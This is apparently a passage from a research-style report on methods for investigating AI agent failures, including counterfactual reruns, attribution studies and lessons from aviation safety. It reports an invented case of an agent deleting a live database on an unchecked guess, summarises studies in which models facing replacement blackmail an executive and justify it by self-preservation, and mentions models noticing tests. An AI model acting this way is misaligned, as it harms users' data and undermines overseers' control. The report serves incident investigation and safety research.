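These scores all measure agreement with a label. If the labels mark the wrong steps, a high score doesn't help a reviewer. Shen and colleagues therefore compared AI judges' readings of transcripts with measured success rates. They restarted a coding agent many times from different points in each of its failed attempts to repair software, and recorded how often it then succeeded. Separately, four AI judges read the transcripts and named the first mistake.

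The judges gave 188 answers on 47 failed runs, and only seven named the step where the chance of success fell most. The researchers measured that chance before and after 95 of the steps the judges had marked, and at 64 of them it did not fall. The results were similar with a second, weaker agent.

The largest drop in the success rate tended to come early, typically 28% of the way through the run, and at a step that looked ordinary. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before that step and in none from after it. In the four runs the researchers examined most closely, the judges tended to mark either a point where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full or the action that followed from it.

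The judges may have read the transcripts correctly despite these results. They had to find the first mistake, and a mistake doesn't always reduce the chance of success, for instance because the agent would usually notice and correct it. But a reviewer who reports the first mistake as the cause will often be wrong.

In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, so no single step was mostly to blame. In such cases, a reviewer should name a stretch of the run as the cause. When Shen and colleagues repeatedly simulated their own method on the curves they had measured, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. The study covers only two agents, both from the Qwen family, on one set of programming tasks.

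The researchers mixed ten successful runs in with the failures as a check. Two of the judges, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, each reported a mistake in eight of the ten. A human reader who did not know the outcomes reported a mistake in only one of them, but was not much better at finding the cause of failures. The researchers measured the chance of success at ten of the steps this reader marked, and at five of them it did not fall.

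Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, inserts an error, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the 12,326 cases in which the error turned success into failure. The responsible step is therefore known, and it passes the but-for test because the run succeeded without the error. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those an agent makes by itself, so a method that scores well on this dataset may still misread a real incident.

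For now, an AI model can suggest steps for a reviewer to examine, but a person should check each suggestion against the record. AI analysts made errors in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as well.

### How far readers agree

If two people read the same transcript independently and name different steps, at least one of their findings needs a closer look. Researchers measure agreement with statistics that subtract what would occur by chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

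κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers agree in 66% of runs. If they are choosing among four equally likely agents, chance agreement is 25% and kappa is 0.55. If they are choosing among 40 equally likely steps, chance agreement is 2.5% and kappa is 0.65, so the same percentage is more impressive for steps than for agents.

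Chen and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, to measure agreement among the experts who labelled TraceElephant. Before the experts discussed their answers, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They then settled the uncertain cases together, so the final labels look more certain than the first readings were.

Readers can agree more closely on what kind of failure occurred. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted failures into 14 types, such as ignoring another agent's input or stopping too early, and reported a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between annotators. The annotators had first compared answers and revised the definitions over several rounds. Reviewers who apply the categories without that preparation should expect less agreement.

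Other researchers label everything an agent does, turn by turn, without looking for a failure. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer a vocabulary of 10 broad actions, such as planning, evaluating and executing, divided into 46 narrower ones and 120 finer categories. Their software splits a transcript into turns and labels the relevant passages. The labels can reveal a gap that is easy to miss in a long text. In the database case, they would show reasoning at step 37 and executing at step 41 with no evaluating in between, which would lead a reviewer to the missing check.

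In the study by Gao and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled 20 sentences. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones. Agreement between an AI labeller and the main human coder was 0.74 and 0.71. The sentences were descriptions of agents from research papers, which are tidier than transcripts, so agreement on a real run may be lower.

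Low agreement does not always mean that someone made a mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible decisive steps, and collects attributions and reasons from multiple experts. In the database case, a reader who names step 14 and one who names step 37 may agree about every event and disagree only on whether the agent would have noticed the label. If they write down their reasons, a later test can settle that question.

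High agreement does not make a finding correct either. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 transcripts in Shen and colleagues' study. Yet the chance of success did not fall at 30 of the 46 steps each model marked in the failed runs. Similar models are not independent readers, so their agreement mostly shows that they read transcripts in the same way.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

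Reviewers know how the incident ended, and this changes how they read the record. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of a little-known war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the background. Each of the others also read that one of four possible outcomes had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

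Students who believed that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57% on average, compared with 34% among those who did not know the result. Knowing an outcome also changed which details students considered relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still showed this hindsight bias, rating the outcome as too likely.

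Knowing the outcome can change how a reviewer interprets the row count at step 39. Staging is a copy of production and may well have as many rows. If the agent was equally likely to see 212,000 rows in either copy, the count was no evidence of which one it was using. But to a reviewer who knows that the agent deleted live data, the count looks like an obvious warning.

Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one experiment, students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. One case concerned a surgeon's decision to perform a risky heart operation. The students received the same information about the risks whether the patient lived or died. Across the cases, their ratings averaged 0.85 after a good outcome and −0.05 after a bad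 one. Many participants in these experiments said that the outcome should not affect such ratings, but it affected theirs.

In the database case, the agent's guess was equally careless whichever copy it was using. But if the table had been in staging, nobody would have reviewed the run, and a user might have praised the agent for working quickly.

In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, advises investigators to reconstruct the situation as it looked to the people in it. They should establish what information those people had at each moment, what they were trying to do and why their actions made sense to them. Dekker warns investigators against collecting scattered details that seem important only because of the outcome, and against comparing each action with a rule they found afterwards.

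Part of this is easier for an AI agent than for a pilot, because a developer can save the exact text the model received. However, reviewers cannot assume that the model used everything in that text. The method also does not excuse the agent. At step 37 it had no evidence about which copy it was using, and this was clear at the time, so its guess was a mistake even without hindsight.

A review team can apply Dekker's advice by giving one reader the timeline with the later steps hidden. The reader records a judgement at each decision point before seeing what happened next. The team can also include some unlabelled successful runs, as Shen and colleagues did. If the reader finds just as many serious mistakes in the successful runs, those mistakes do not explain the failure.

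Hiding the outcome can make the reader less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the AI reader found the labelled step in 30.3% of cases when it knew the correct answer to the agents' task, and in 26.1% when it did not. It is therefore sensible to read the record without the outcome first, write down the findings, and then reread it with the outcome.

### Reading for hypotheses, then testing them

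*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use reading the record without relying on it as proof. The study tested AI agents that shop on a user's behalf. Each agent had to buy the one product that best matched a request, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. In ordinary versions of nine simulated marketplaces, five models bought the best match in 78.6% of runs. When the marketplaces used common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and prices that rise later in the purchase, the figure fell to 17.3%.

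To find out why, the researchers drew 200 runs at random from the 1,560 in their main test, covering both versions and all five models. The review had four stages:

1. One researcher read some of the runs without fixed categories and noted where an agent's reasoning or actions departed from the user's request.
2. The team turned these notes into a codebook. It covered how the agent understood the request, when it stopped searching and how it established the facts.
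3. The same researcher labelled all 200 runs, while software extracted anything that the action log could show, such as which pages the agent had visited.
4. A second researcher checked the labels, and the two discussed their disagreements.

The second researcher checked existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, so the review can't provide an independent measure of agreement. This matters less than it would in most reviews, because Li and colleagues treated the recurring behaviours as hypotheses about what caused the failures, rather than using the labels as evidence. They tested each hypothesis while holding the products and the facts about them fixed.

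The first hypothesis was that agents stop searching too soon. The researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Greater visibility can't explain the whole change, since agents had already found the product in most runs.

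The reading also suggested that agents invent priorities between equally important preferences. To test this, the researchers reversed the order of two such preferences in the requests. Of the products they had inspected, the agents chose the one that was best on preference A in 45 of 50 runs when A came first, and the one that was best on B in 41 of 50 when B came first.

Agents seemed to buy before they had settled important facts. When the search results showed only a basic price and the full price appeared later, GPT-5.6 Terra made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs, each time buying the product whose full price appeared late. The same change reduced the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 100% to 83%.

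The researchers then built a scaffold that made the agent write down the user's priorities before starting and gave it a tool for checking its decision before buying. On the hardest tasks, where the best product was hidden among more than 2,000, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from zero to 80%. With the checking tool alone it rose to 66.7%, and with the written priorities alone to 6.7%. Invented priorities were therefore a real weakness but accounted for little of the failure on these tasks, which the researchers could not have learned from reading the record alone.

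These tests support general claims but not claims about single runs. The closest evidence on particular runs comes from 23 failures in which an agent found the best product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a fact. These failures covered 19 combinations of model, task and marketplace version. In 13 of the 19, another attempt handled the fact correctly and succeeded. The mishandled fact is therefore a likely cause of those failures, although the successful attempts may have differed in other ways.

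## Running the system again to test a cause

Li and colleagues tested their ideas about shopping agents by changing the marketplace and running the agents again. After an incident, reviewers can similarly restore the situation at a chosen step of the run that went wrong, change one thing, let the agent continue, and see whether the outcome differs.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something earlier in its run should have to run the agent again to test that claim. Several methods for tracing failures define a cause by what would have happened without it, but then ask an AI model to estimate this from the transcript. The paper proposes a stricter standard, in which the same agent continues from the same restored state with a history that differs only in the supposed cause.

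### The procedure

A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Restore the context and the environment at a chosen step. The environment is everything the agent could read or change, such as files and databases.
2. Let the agent continue many times with nothing changed, and count how often the harm occurs.
3. Restore the same point again, change one thing, and let the agent continue as many times as before.
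4. Compare the two rates.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a strict version of this test for agents in simulated environments. The software repeats every recorded action from the start of the run and continues only if each tool output matches the record byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the same model continue from there. As a placebo, it replays the original action at that step, and it subtracts the success rate after the placebo from the success rate after the change.

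Unchanged reruns are needed even though the outcome of the original run is known, because a run that failed once may succeed when repeated. *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden failures in groups of agents, restored runs at a faulty step and compared what happened with and without a correction. In one of its seven set-ups, where the agents solved maths problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded on a rerun with no correction, and correcting the step brought no clear further benefit. In four other set-ups the correction did help. A reviewer who corrected one step, reran the agent once and saw it succeed could not tell whether the correction had made the difference.

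### The database case in numbers

Suppose the reviewers investigating the deleted customer table can restore the coding agent at two points. Both the case and the results below are invented. The results replace the rough probabilities used earlier to illustrate the drop at each step.

| Starting point | Change | Reruns that deleted the live table |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 14 | None | 24 of 100 |
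| Before step 14 | Label "production" restored | 2 of 100 |
| Just before step 41 | None | 91 of 100 |
| Just before step 41 | Read-only credentials | 0 of 100 |

Restoring the label reduces the deletion rate by 22 percentage points. To find the margin of error, the reviewers first calculate the standard error of the difference:

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 100 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.045

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 22 points, is about 13 to 31 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

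This result supports a finding about the deployed system, since the reviewers changed only what the scaffold passed to the model. They had to add the label and nothing else. If they had switched off the shortening of long outputs, the model would also have received 400 more lines of text, and any of those lines might have caused the result.

The unchanged reruns also show that the missing label did not make the deletion inevitable, since the agent kept the table in 76 of 100 reruns without the label. However, all 100 reruns start from one situation, so they are weak evidence of the model's disposition. The researcher's several hundred runs on similar tasks are better evidence.

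The reruns from just before step 41 support a finding about the run, because the agent was already very likely to delete the table by then. It did something else in nine reruns. The risk rose from 24% to 91% between the two starting points, so an earlier part of the run had mostly determined what the agent did at step 41. More reruns, from immediately before and after the guess at step 37, would show how much of the rise came from the guess.

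With read-only credentials, the agent still sends the command, but the database refuses it. This supports another finding about the deployed system, that its permissions made the deletion possible. It doesn't show that the model is any safer, because the model behaves as it did before. Reviewers should therefore count attempts separately from deletions and check what the agent does after the refusal, since an agent that searches for other credentials could still delete the table.

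If full reruns are too expensive, reviewers can test a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes software that keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits only the context at one decision, and compares what the model does next. It distinguishes several faults, including missing information and information buried in other text. In the database case, the reviewers could compare step 37 with no label, with the label near the top, and with the label on line 480 of a complete output. If the model guessed "staging" as often with the label on line 480 as with no label, restoring the full output would not be enough to fix the fault. Such a test shows what affects the guess, but not how often the guess leads to the company losing its table.

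The test needs a further adjustment for groups of agents, because several agents or steps may each be enough to cause the harm. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which holds the shared history fixed and varies only one agent's message or action. It also describes Causal Agent Replay, which calculates Shapley values, the average effect of an event over different combinations of the other events. This can reveal two commands that duplicate each other, even if removing either one alone would change nothing.

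### Would this very run have gone otherwise?

The reruns measure how often a run like this one ends in deletion, but the company may want to know whether the label would have prevented the deletion in the original run. The 22-point difference does not show that, because it is an average over all the reruns, including the 76 in which the table survived anyway.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study a measure that comes closer. The probability of necessity is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both the cause and the harm did occur. Experiments usually cannot determine it exactly, but they can set limits on it. Without the label, 24 in 100 reruns end in deletion. With the label, only 2 in 100 do, so at most 2 of the 24 would have ended in deletion anyway. At least 22 of the 24 therefore depended on the missing label:

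probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.92

The upper limit here is 1. The result assumes that whatever made the label go missing did not also affect the deletion in some other way, an assumption statisticians call exogeneity, or no confounding. The reviewers can guarantee this in the reruns because they decide which ones get the label. They must also assume that the original run was like the reruns, with the same model, settings and data.

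If restoring the label can never cause a deletion that would not otherwise have happened, the probability is exactly 0.92. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. It could fail here, for instance if the label occasionally made the system confuse two tables that it would otherwise have distinguished. In that case 0.92 is only the lower limit.

The limit is an estimate, and it depends heavily on the two deletions that occurred with the label restored. Allowing for sampling error, it could be from about 0.66 to 0.98. Even the low end of that range makes the missing label more likely than not to have been necessary. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as enough for legal responsibility, which corresponds to a probability of necessity of at least 0.5.

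Experiments can also mislead when the case in question differs from the cases in the experiment. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it, which suggests that the drug was necessary for as few as one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. The lawsuit also includes records of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, two died, and of the 1,000 who declined it, 28 died. At the experiment's rate of 1.4%, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. All 28 of those deaths occurred among the patients who declined it, so the two who took it and died would have lived without it. Similarly, records from ordinary use of the coding agent could show that the runs in which labels go missing differ from the reviewers' reruns.

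The probability of necessity also ignores the steps between the cause and the harm, and Tian and Pearl warn that it is too crude for processes with several stages. It treats the incident as a typical rerun that ended in deletion, although the reviewers know much more about the incident, such as the exact words at step 37. Its restriction to causes and outcomes with only two values is less of a problem now. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves the tightest possible bounds for cases with more values, such as a run that could delete the live table, delete the test copy or delete nothing.

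### Holding the chance element fixed

Each rerun makes new random choices, so rerunning the system, however many times, cannot recreate the ones made in the original run. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an intervention, which changes the system and produces new outputs, from a counterfactual, which is what a particular past output would have been if the system had been different. Two systems can respond identically to every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. To work out a counterfactual, investigators need to know how the system makes its random choices.

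A program called a sampler draws each of the model's tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the Gumbel-max method, the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the t with the highest value of log p(t) + u(t)

Here p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is random noise. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution so that the sampler picks each token with probability p(t).

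Suppose the model is choosing between "staging" and "production" at step 37, and the label changes their probabilities from 60% and 40% to 10% and 90%. The table shows two sets of noise that the sampler might have drawn.

| Noise for "staging" | Noise for "production" | Choice without the label | Choice with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | "staging" (−0.2 against −0.8) | "production" (−2.0 against 0.0) |
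| 3.0 | 0.1 | "staging" (2.5 against −0.8) | "staging" (0.7 against 0.0) |

The original transcript contains "staging" in both rows, but the label would have changed that word only in the top row. Someone who knows the noise can tell which row describes the incident.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator for every token, which takes little storage, and use it to recreate the sampling noise later. Starting from the same random seed is not enough, because an edit can change the number of tokens and so shift which noise goes with which part of the text. In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model generate the rest again. With new noise, the story departed from the original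 within a few words, whereas with the original noise the next part stayed the same before the plot changed. Across 2,000 prompts, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than drawing new noise did.

If nobody saved the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues' method infers noise that could have produced the text. In the example above, the method gives a 1 in 6 chance (0.1 ÷ 0.6) that the model would have written "staging" even with the label, and a 5 in 6 chance that it would have written "production".

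These answers depend on a property of the Gumbel-max method called counterfactual stability. Under this property, the sampler keeps its original choice unless the change makes another token more likely relative to that choice. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge a recent argument that the property is not always appropriate and needs justifying for each application. If the developer's sampler worked differently, the same probabilities could give a different answer about the same run.

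Keeping the same tokens can also be the wrong aim. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent in a game that meets a bear and picks option 2, hiding. A token-based method for predicting what the agent would have done on meeting a lion makes option 2 more likely, but in the lion scene option 2 means facing the animal. The researchers propose first classifying the action by its meaning, here as cautious, and then predicting another cautious action. Similarly, the useful question about the database agent is whether it would again have acted on an unchecked guess, whatever words it used.

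A developer can recreate the exact noise only if it saved the generator's state during the run. Even then, the method reproduces only the sampler's randomness, not other sources of chance, such as how quickly the database replies. For most incidents, the best available answer is probably a range for the probability of necessity.

### Testing a sentence of reasoning

Reviewers can also use reruns to test whether a sentence in the chain of thought affected the outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 10 maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 chains of thought averaged 144 sentences.

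For each sentence, the researchers restarted the model 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something else, and 100 times from just after it. They used only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original, and compared the final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(a) × log [p(a) ÷ q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of reruns that gave answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. D is zero if the sentence did not change how often each answer appeared, and grows as those frequencies differ more.

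Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered had the largest effects, and sentences that carried out a calculation had smaller ones. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, so calculations rank highest by that measure. However, an earlier plan may have made the calculation almost certain to follow, just as the deletion at step 41 followed from earlier steps.

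Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied the approach to misconduct. In their scenario, a company plans to replace its AI assistant, and the assistant finds emails about an executive's affair. The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models, and made 100 reruns for each sentence. A model often restates a removed idea later, so they kept removing an idea until it no longer reappeared in the rest of the chain, and counted how many attempts this took.

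Removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" hardly changed what the models did (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), although a reader looking for a motive would probably choose them. These sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Sentences about planning the blackmail had larger effects. The researchers conclude that the statements about survival were probably justifications and did not drive the decision.

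Macar and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out self-preservation, since a model could be influenced by something it never writes down. Another reason for caution is that their prompt told the models to consider their ability to keep pursuing their goals, much like the instruction that raised Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate. With their prompt still in the context, removing a sentence expressing a similar thought might change little, even if the thought mattered.

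Macar and colleagues argue from results like these that a single chain of thought is too small a unit for explaining a reasoning model. The same prompt could have led to many other chains, and one chain cannot show which of its sentences made a difference. They therefore study the whole range of chains the model might write. That approach is clearly right for claims about a model's disposition. A reviewer explaining one incident still has a particular run as the unit of analysis, but needs many alternative continuations as units of observation to test the effect of any sentence in it.

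Sometimes a single sentence is too small a unit to test. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt with no hint, and let the model finish it 100 times. The longer the copied part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, so a reviewer would have to name the whole stretch of reasoning as the cause to keep it proportional to the effect.

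### Checking that a rerun is a fair test

The result of a rerun depends on how well the reviewers have restored the original conditions. Five problems are common enough that each needs its own check.

**The same input can produce different outputs.** Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose its most probable token, which should give the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 such runs of Qwen3-235B with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

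The differences came from other people's requests. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference in a total can change which token ranks first. When Thinking Machines Lab made the calculation independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

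Fixing the random seed does not solve this, because the seed controls only the sampling and not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The arithmetic also matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on those near 0 or 1. It is therefore most likely to matter where more than one option has a substantial probability, such as "staging" and "production".

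Reviewers should run the unchanged condition many times at the incident's original settings and report how much the results vary. They should also alternate the changed and unchanged reruns so that server load affects both equally. An exact replay needs a server that removes the variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, which slows down only the requests that need reproducible output, as an alternative to Thinking Machines Lab's method. Even with reproducible reruns, reviewers cannot recover the original arithmetic if nobody recorded how the server grouped its requests.

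**The environment has changed.** In the database case, the live table no longer exists, and engineers may have changed the permissions since. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* notes that text records cannot restore hidden state, undo irreversible operations or return an outside service to its earlier state. The reviewers therefore need a copy of the database from before the deletion, kept separate from the company's real systems. They can check the copy by replaying the recorded actions and comparing every output with the original, as in *ReplayRCA*. The first mismatch shows where the restoration fails.

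Even a perfect match between the original and rerun outputs is only a partial check, because the restored context may differ in something the agent had not yet looked at. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the quality of the restored context as a question to settle before looking for causes, and does not take matching outputs as evidence that a repair would work.

A user's side of a conversation is harder to restore than a database, because the user might have written something else if the model had replied differently. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and then replays the user's original messages. This keeps the user's side the same, but a later message may respond to something the model no longer said. Reviewers should read the replayed conversations and stop the comparison where they no longer make sense.

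**Edited text may be unlike anything the model would write.** Many researchers test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues compared this with letting the model write many alternatives at the same point and choosing one with the desired meaning. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. Handwritten sentences also had little effect on how often the models used blackmail, while some kinds of model-written sentence eliminated it. Inserting a sentence the model would not have written can therefore make a real cause appear to have no effect.

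Reviewers can check a replacement thought by letting the model propose it. If the model never writes the desired thought in several hundred attempts, the reviewers should report this, because the model may not have been able to produce it. Restoring the label at step 14 avoids most of this problem, since the database actually returned that text.

**The model may take the rerun for a test.** An agent that thinks a database is fake may delete it more readily, or may behave better because it thinks someone is watching. Reviewers can search the reruns for remarks that the results are fabricated, which GPT-6 Astra made in most of its runs in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations. They can then compare the frequency of these remarks with that in the original transcript, since Anthropic's models also wrote during the real incidents that they were in a simulation. A model may also suspect a test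 without writing it down, so a better check is to repeat the reruns with more realistic names, dates and data. If the deletion rate changes, the earlier reruns were a poor guide to the incident.

**The model may be unavailable.** The developer may have withdrawn it or replaced it under the same name. Outside reviewers may also be refused access, as happened to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack with the main model involved. Reviewers can check that they have the right version by asking for its exact identifier, then sending it inputs from before the incident and comparing the outputs, or ideally the token probabilities, with the stored ones.

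If only a later model is available, only some findings carry over. Read-only credentials would stop any model from deleting the table with that command. But the effect of the missing label depends on how the model handles gaps in its information, so a newer model's deletion rate could be far from 24%.

### Where a disposition came from

None of these reruns can explain why the model tends to act on guesses, because they all use the fully trained model. To investigate that, the developer can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The developer gives each checkpoint the same tasks, scaffold and permissions, and looks for the stage at which the behaviour becomes more common.

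Bogdan and colleagues compared a model trained to reason with the model it was built from. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much it draws on each piece of earlier text. In the reasoning model, some heads appeared to concentrate more on single sentences. Because the comparison covered only two versions, it couldn't show when during training this difference developed.

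In the database case, suppose that an early checkpoint deletes the live table in 5 of 100 reruns from before step 14, a later one in 6, and the final model in 24. The developer would look for the origin of the behaviour between the later checkpoint and the final model. However, the early checkpoint might delete the table less often because it often stops before it has to choose between checking and guessing. The developer should therefore also count the reruns that reach that choice, and compare deletion rates among them.

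The comparison is also unfair if every checkpoint has to continue a chain of thought that the final model wrote, for the same reason that handwritten edits are unreliable. Each checkpoint should write its own reasoning from the start of the task. The developer should also use many different tasks with missing information, not only the one with the customer table.

A sudden rise between two checkpoints narrows the cause to one period of training, but the developer may have changed the data, the rewards and the instructions during that period. To separate their effects, the developer can run ablations like those METR proposes, going back to the earlier checkpoint and repeating that part of the training without the suspected ingredients. It should leave them out one at a time and then in pairs, in case either of two ingredients is enough on its own to teach the model to guess.

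## How other safety-critical fields choose what to investigate

Investigators of plane crashes, road deaths and hospital accidents can rarely rerun the event, unlike the developer of an AI model. They have had to find other ways to decide how far back from the last mistake to look, and their main methods differ in their unit of analysis.

### Prevention as the purpose

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. Clause 3.1, quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". An article of British law headed *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents* uses almost the same wording.

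Under the clause, investigators ask which change would prevent another accident, and leave courts and employers to decide who should be held responsible for this one. This separation also helps investigators get evidence, because a pilot who fears prosecution has good reason to say nothing. Clause 5.12 therefore restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation. A country may release them only if its designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future investigations.

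Annex 13 also gives rights to countries not running the investigation. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a country with many citizens among the victims may send an expert, who can visit the scene and receive the facts and the final report. No comparable treaty covers AI incidents. OpenAI took almost three months to report the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics website to the country.

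Investigators who follow a rule against blame still have to decide how far back to look. Dekker contrasts an old view, in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a new view, in which it is the starting point. On the new view, an investigator who finds an error then asks how people's tools, tasks and organisation led to it. Dekker includes "managerial deficiencies" among the labels investigators use for human error. So a reviewer who blames a manager instead of a pilot and stops there is still following the old view, even though the unit of analysis has changed.

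### Layers, levels and maps

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures are the mistakes of people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots and nurses. Latent failures come from designers and managers, and may go unnoticed for years. Reason later pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. In the database case, the defences could have been narrow credentials, a confirmation step and a usable backup.

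The picture can mislead if the layers share a weakness. Suppose these three defences each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail at once one time in 1,000 (0.1³). If they always fail together, for instance because one manager cancelled the reviews that kept them all working, that happens one time in ten. A reviewer should therefore look for decisions that affected several layers at once.

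Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's model into a four-level set of categories, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which they first developed for US military aviation. Ezell and colleagues drew on HFACS, among other sources, for their framework for agent incidents.

| HFACS level | What it covers | Possible finding in the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the operator | The agent deleted a table on the basis of a guess |
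| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Surroundings, the operator's condition and teamwork | The scaffold cut off the label "production" |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight or planning, and known problems left alone | A team leader gave the agent credentials for live data |
| Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | The company had no rule on approving deletions |

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed a broader method called AcciMap. An analyst draws a diagram with six levels, from government policy down to equipment and surroundings, and uses arrows to link causes across them. *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, describes the theory behind it. Decisions at the higher levels should shape what happens below, and information about the real state of the work should travel back up. If either flow breaks down, the people in charge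 lose control of the danger.

Rasmussen also argued that people's normal work gradually creates the conditions for an accident, until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour triggers it. An AcciMap can therefore explain an accident without identifying an unusual mistake. In the database case, the agent may have guessed the same way on many earlier days, and the guess did damage only when the agent had access to the live table.

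### Control relations instead of events

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing failures one by one. In her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a controller sends instructions to whatever it controls and receives feedback. The controller may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, and it acts on its picture of the situation, called its process model. An accident happens when this control fails to enforce a limit needed for safety, which is possible even if every component works as designed.

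The unit of analysis is therefore a control relation, made up of a controller, the thing it controls, and the instructions and feedback between them. Control can be inadequate in four ways:

- The controller doesn't give an instruction that safety requires.
- It gives an instruction that creates a danger.
- It gives the instruction too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the action too soon or continues it for too long.

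Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) applies this model to past accidents. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the analysis into five parts, which would apply to the invented database case as follows, with some further details added for the example.

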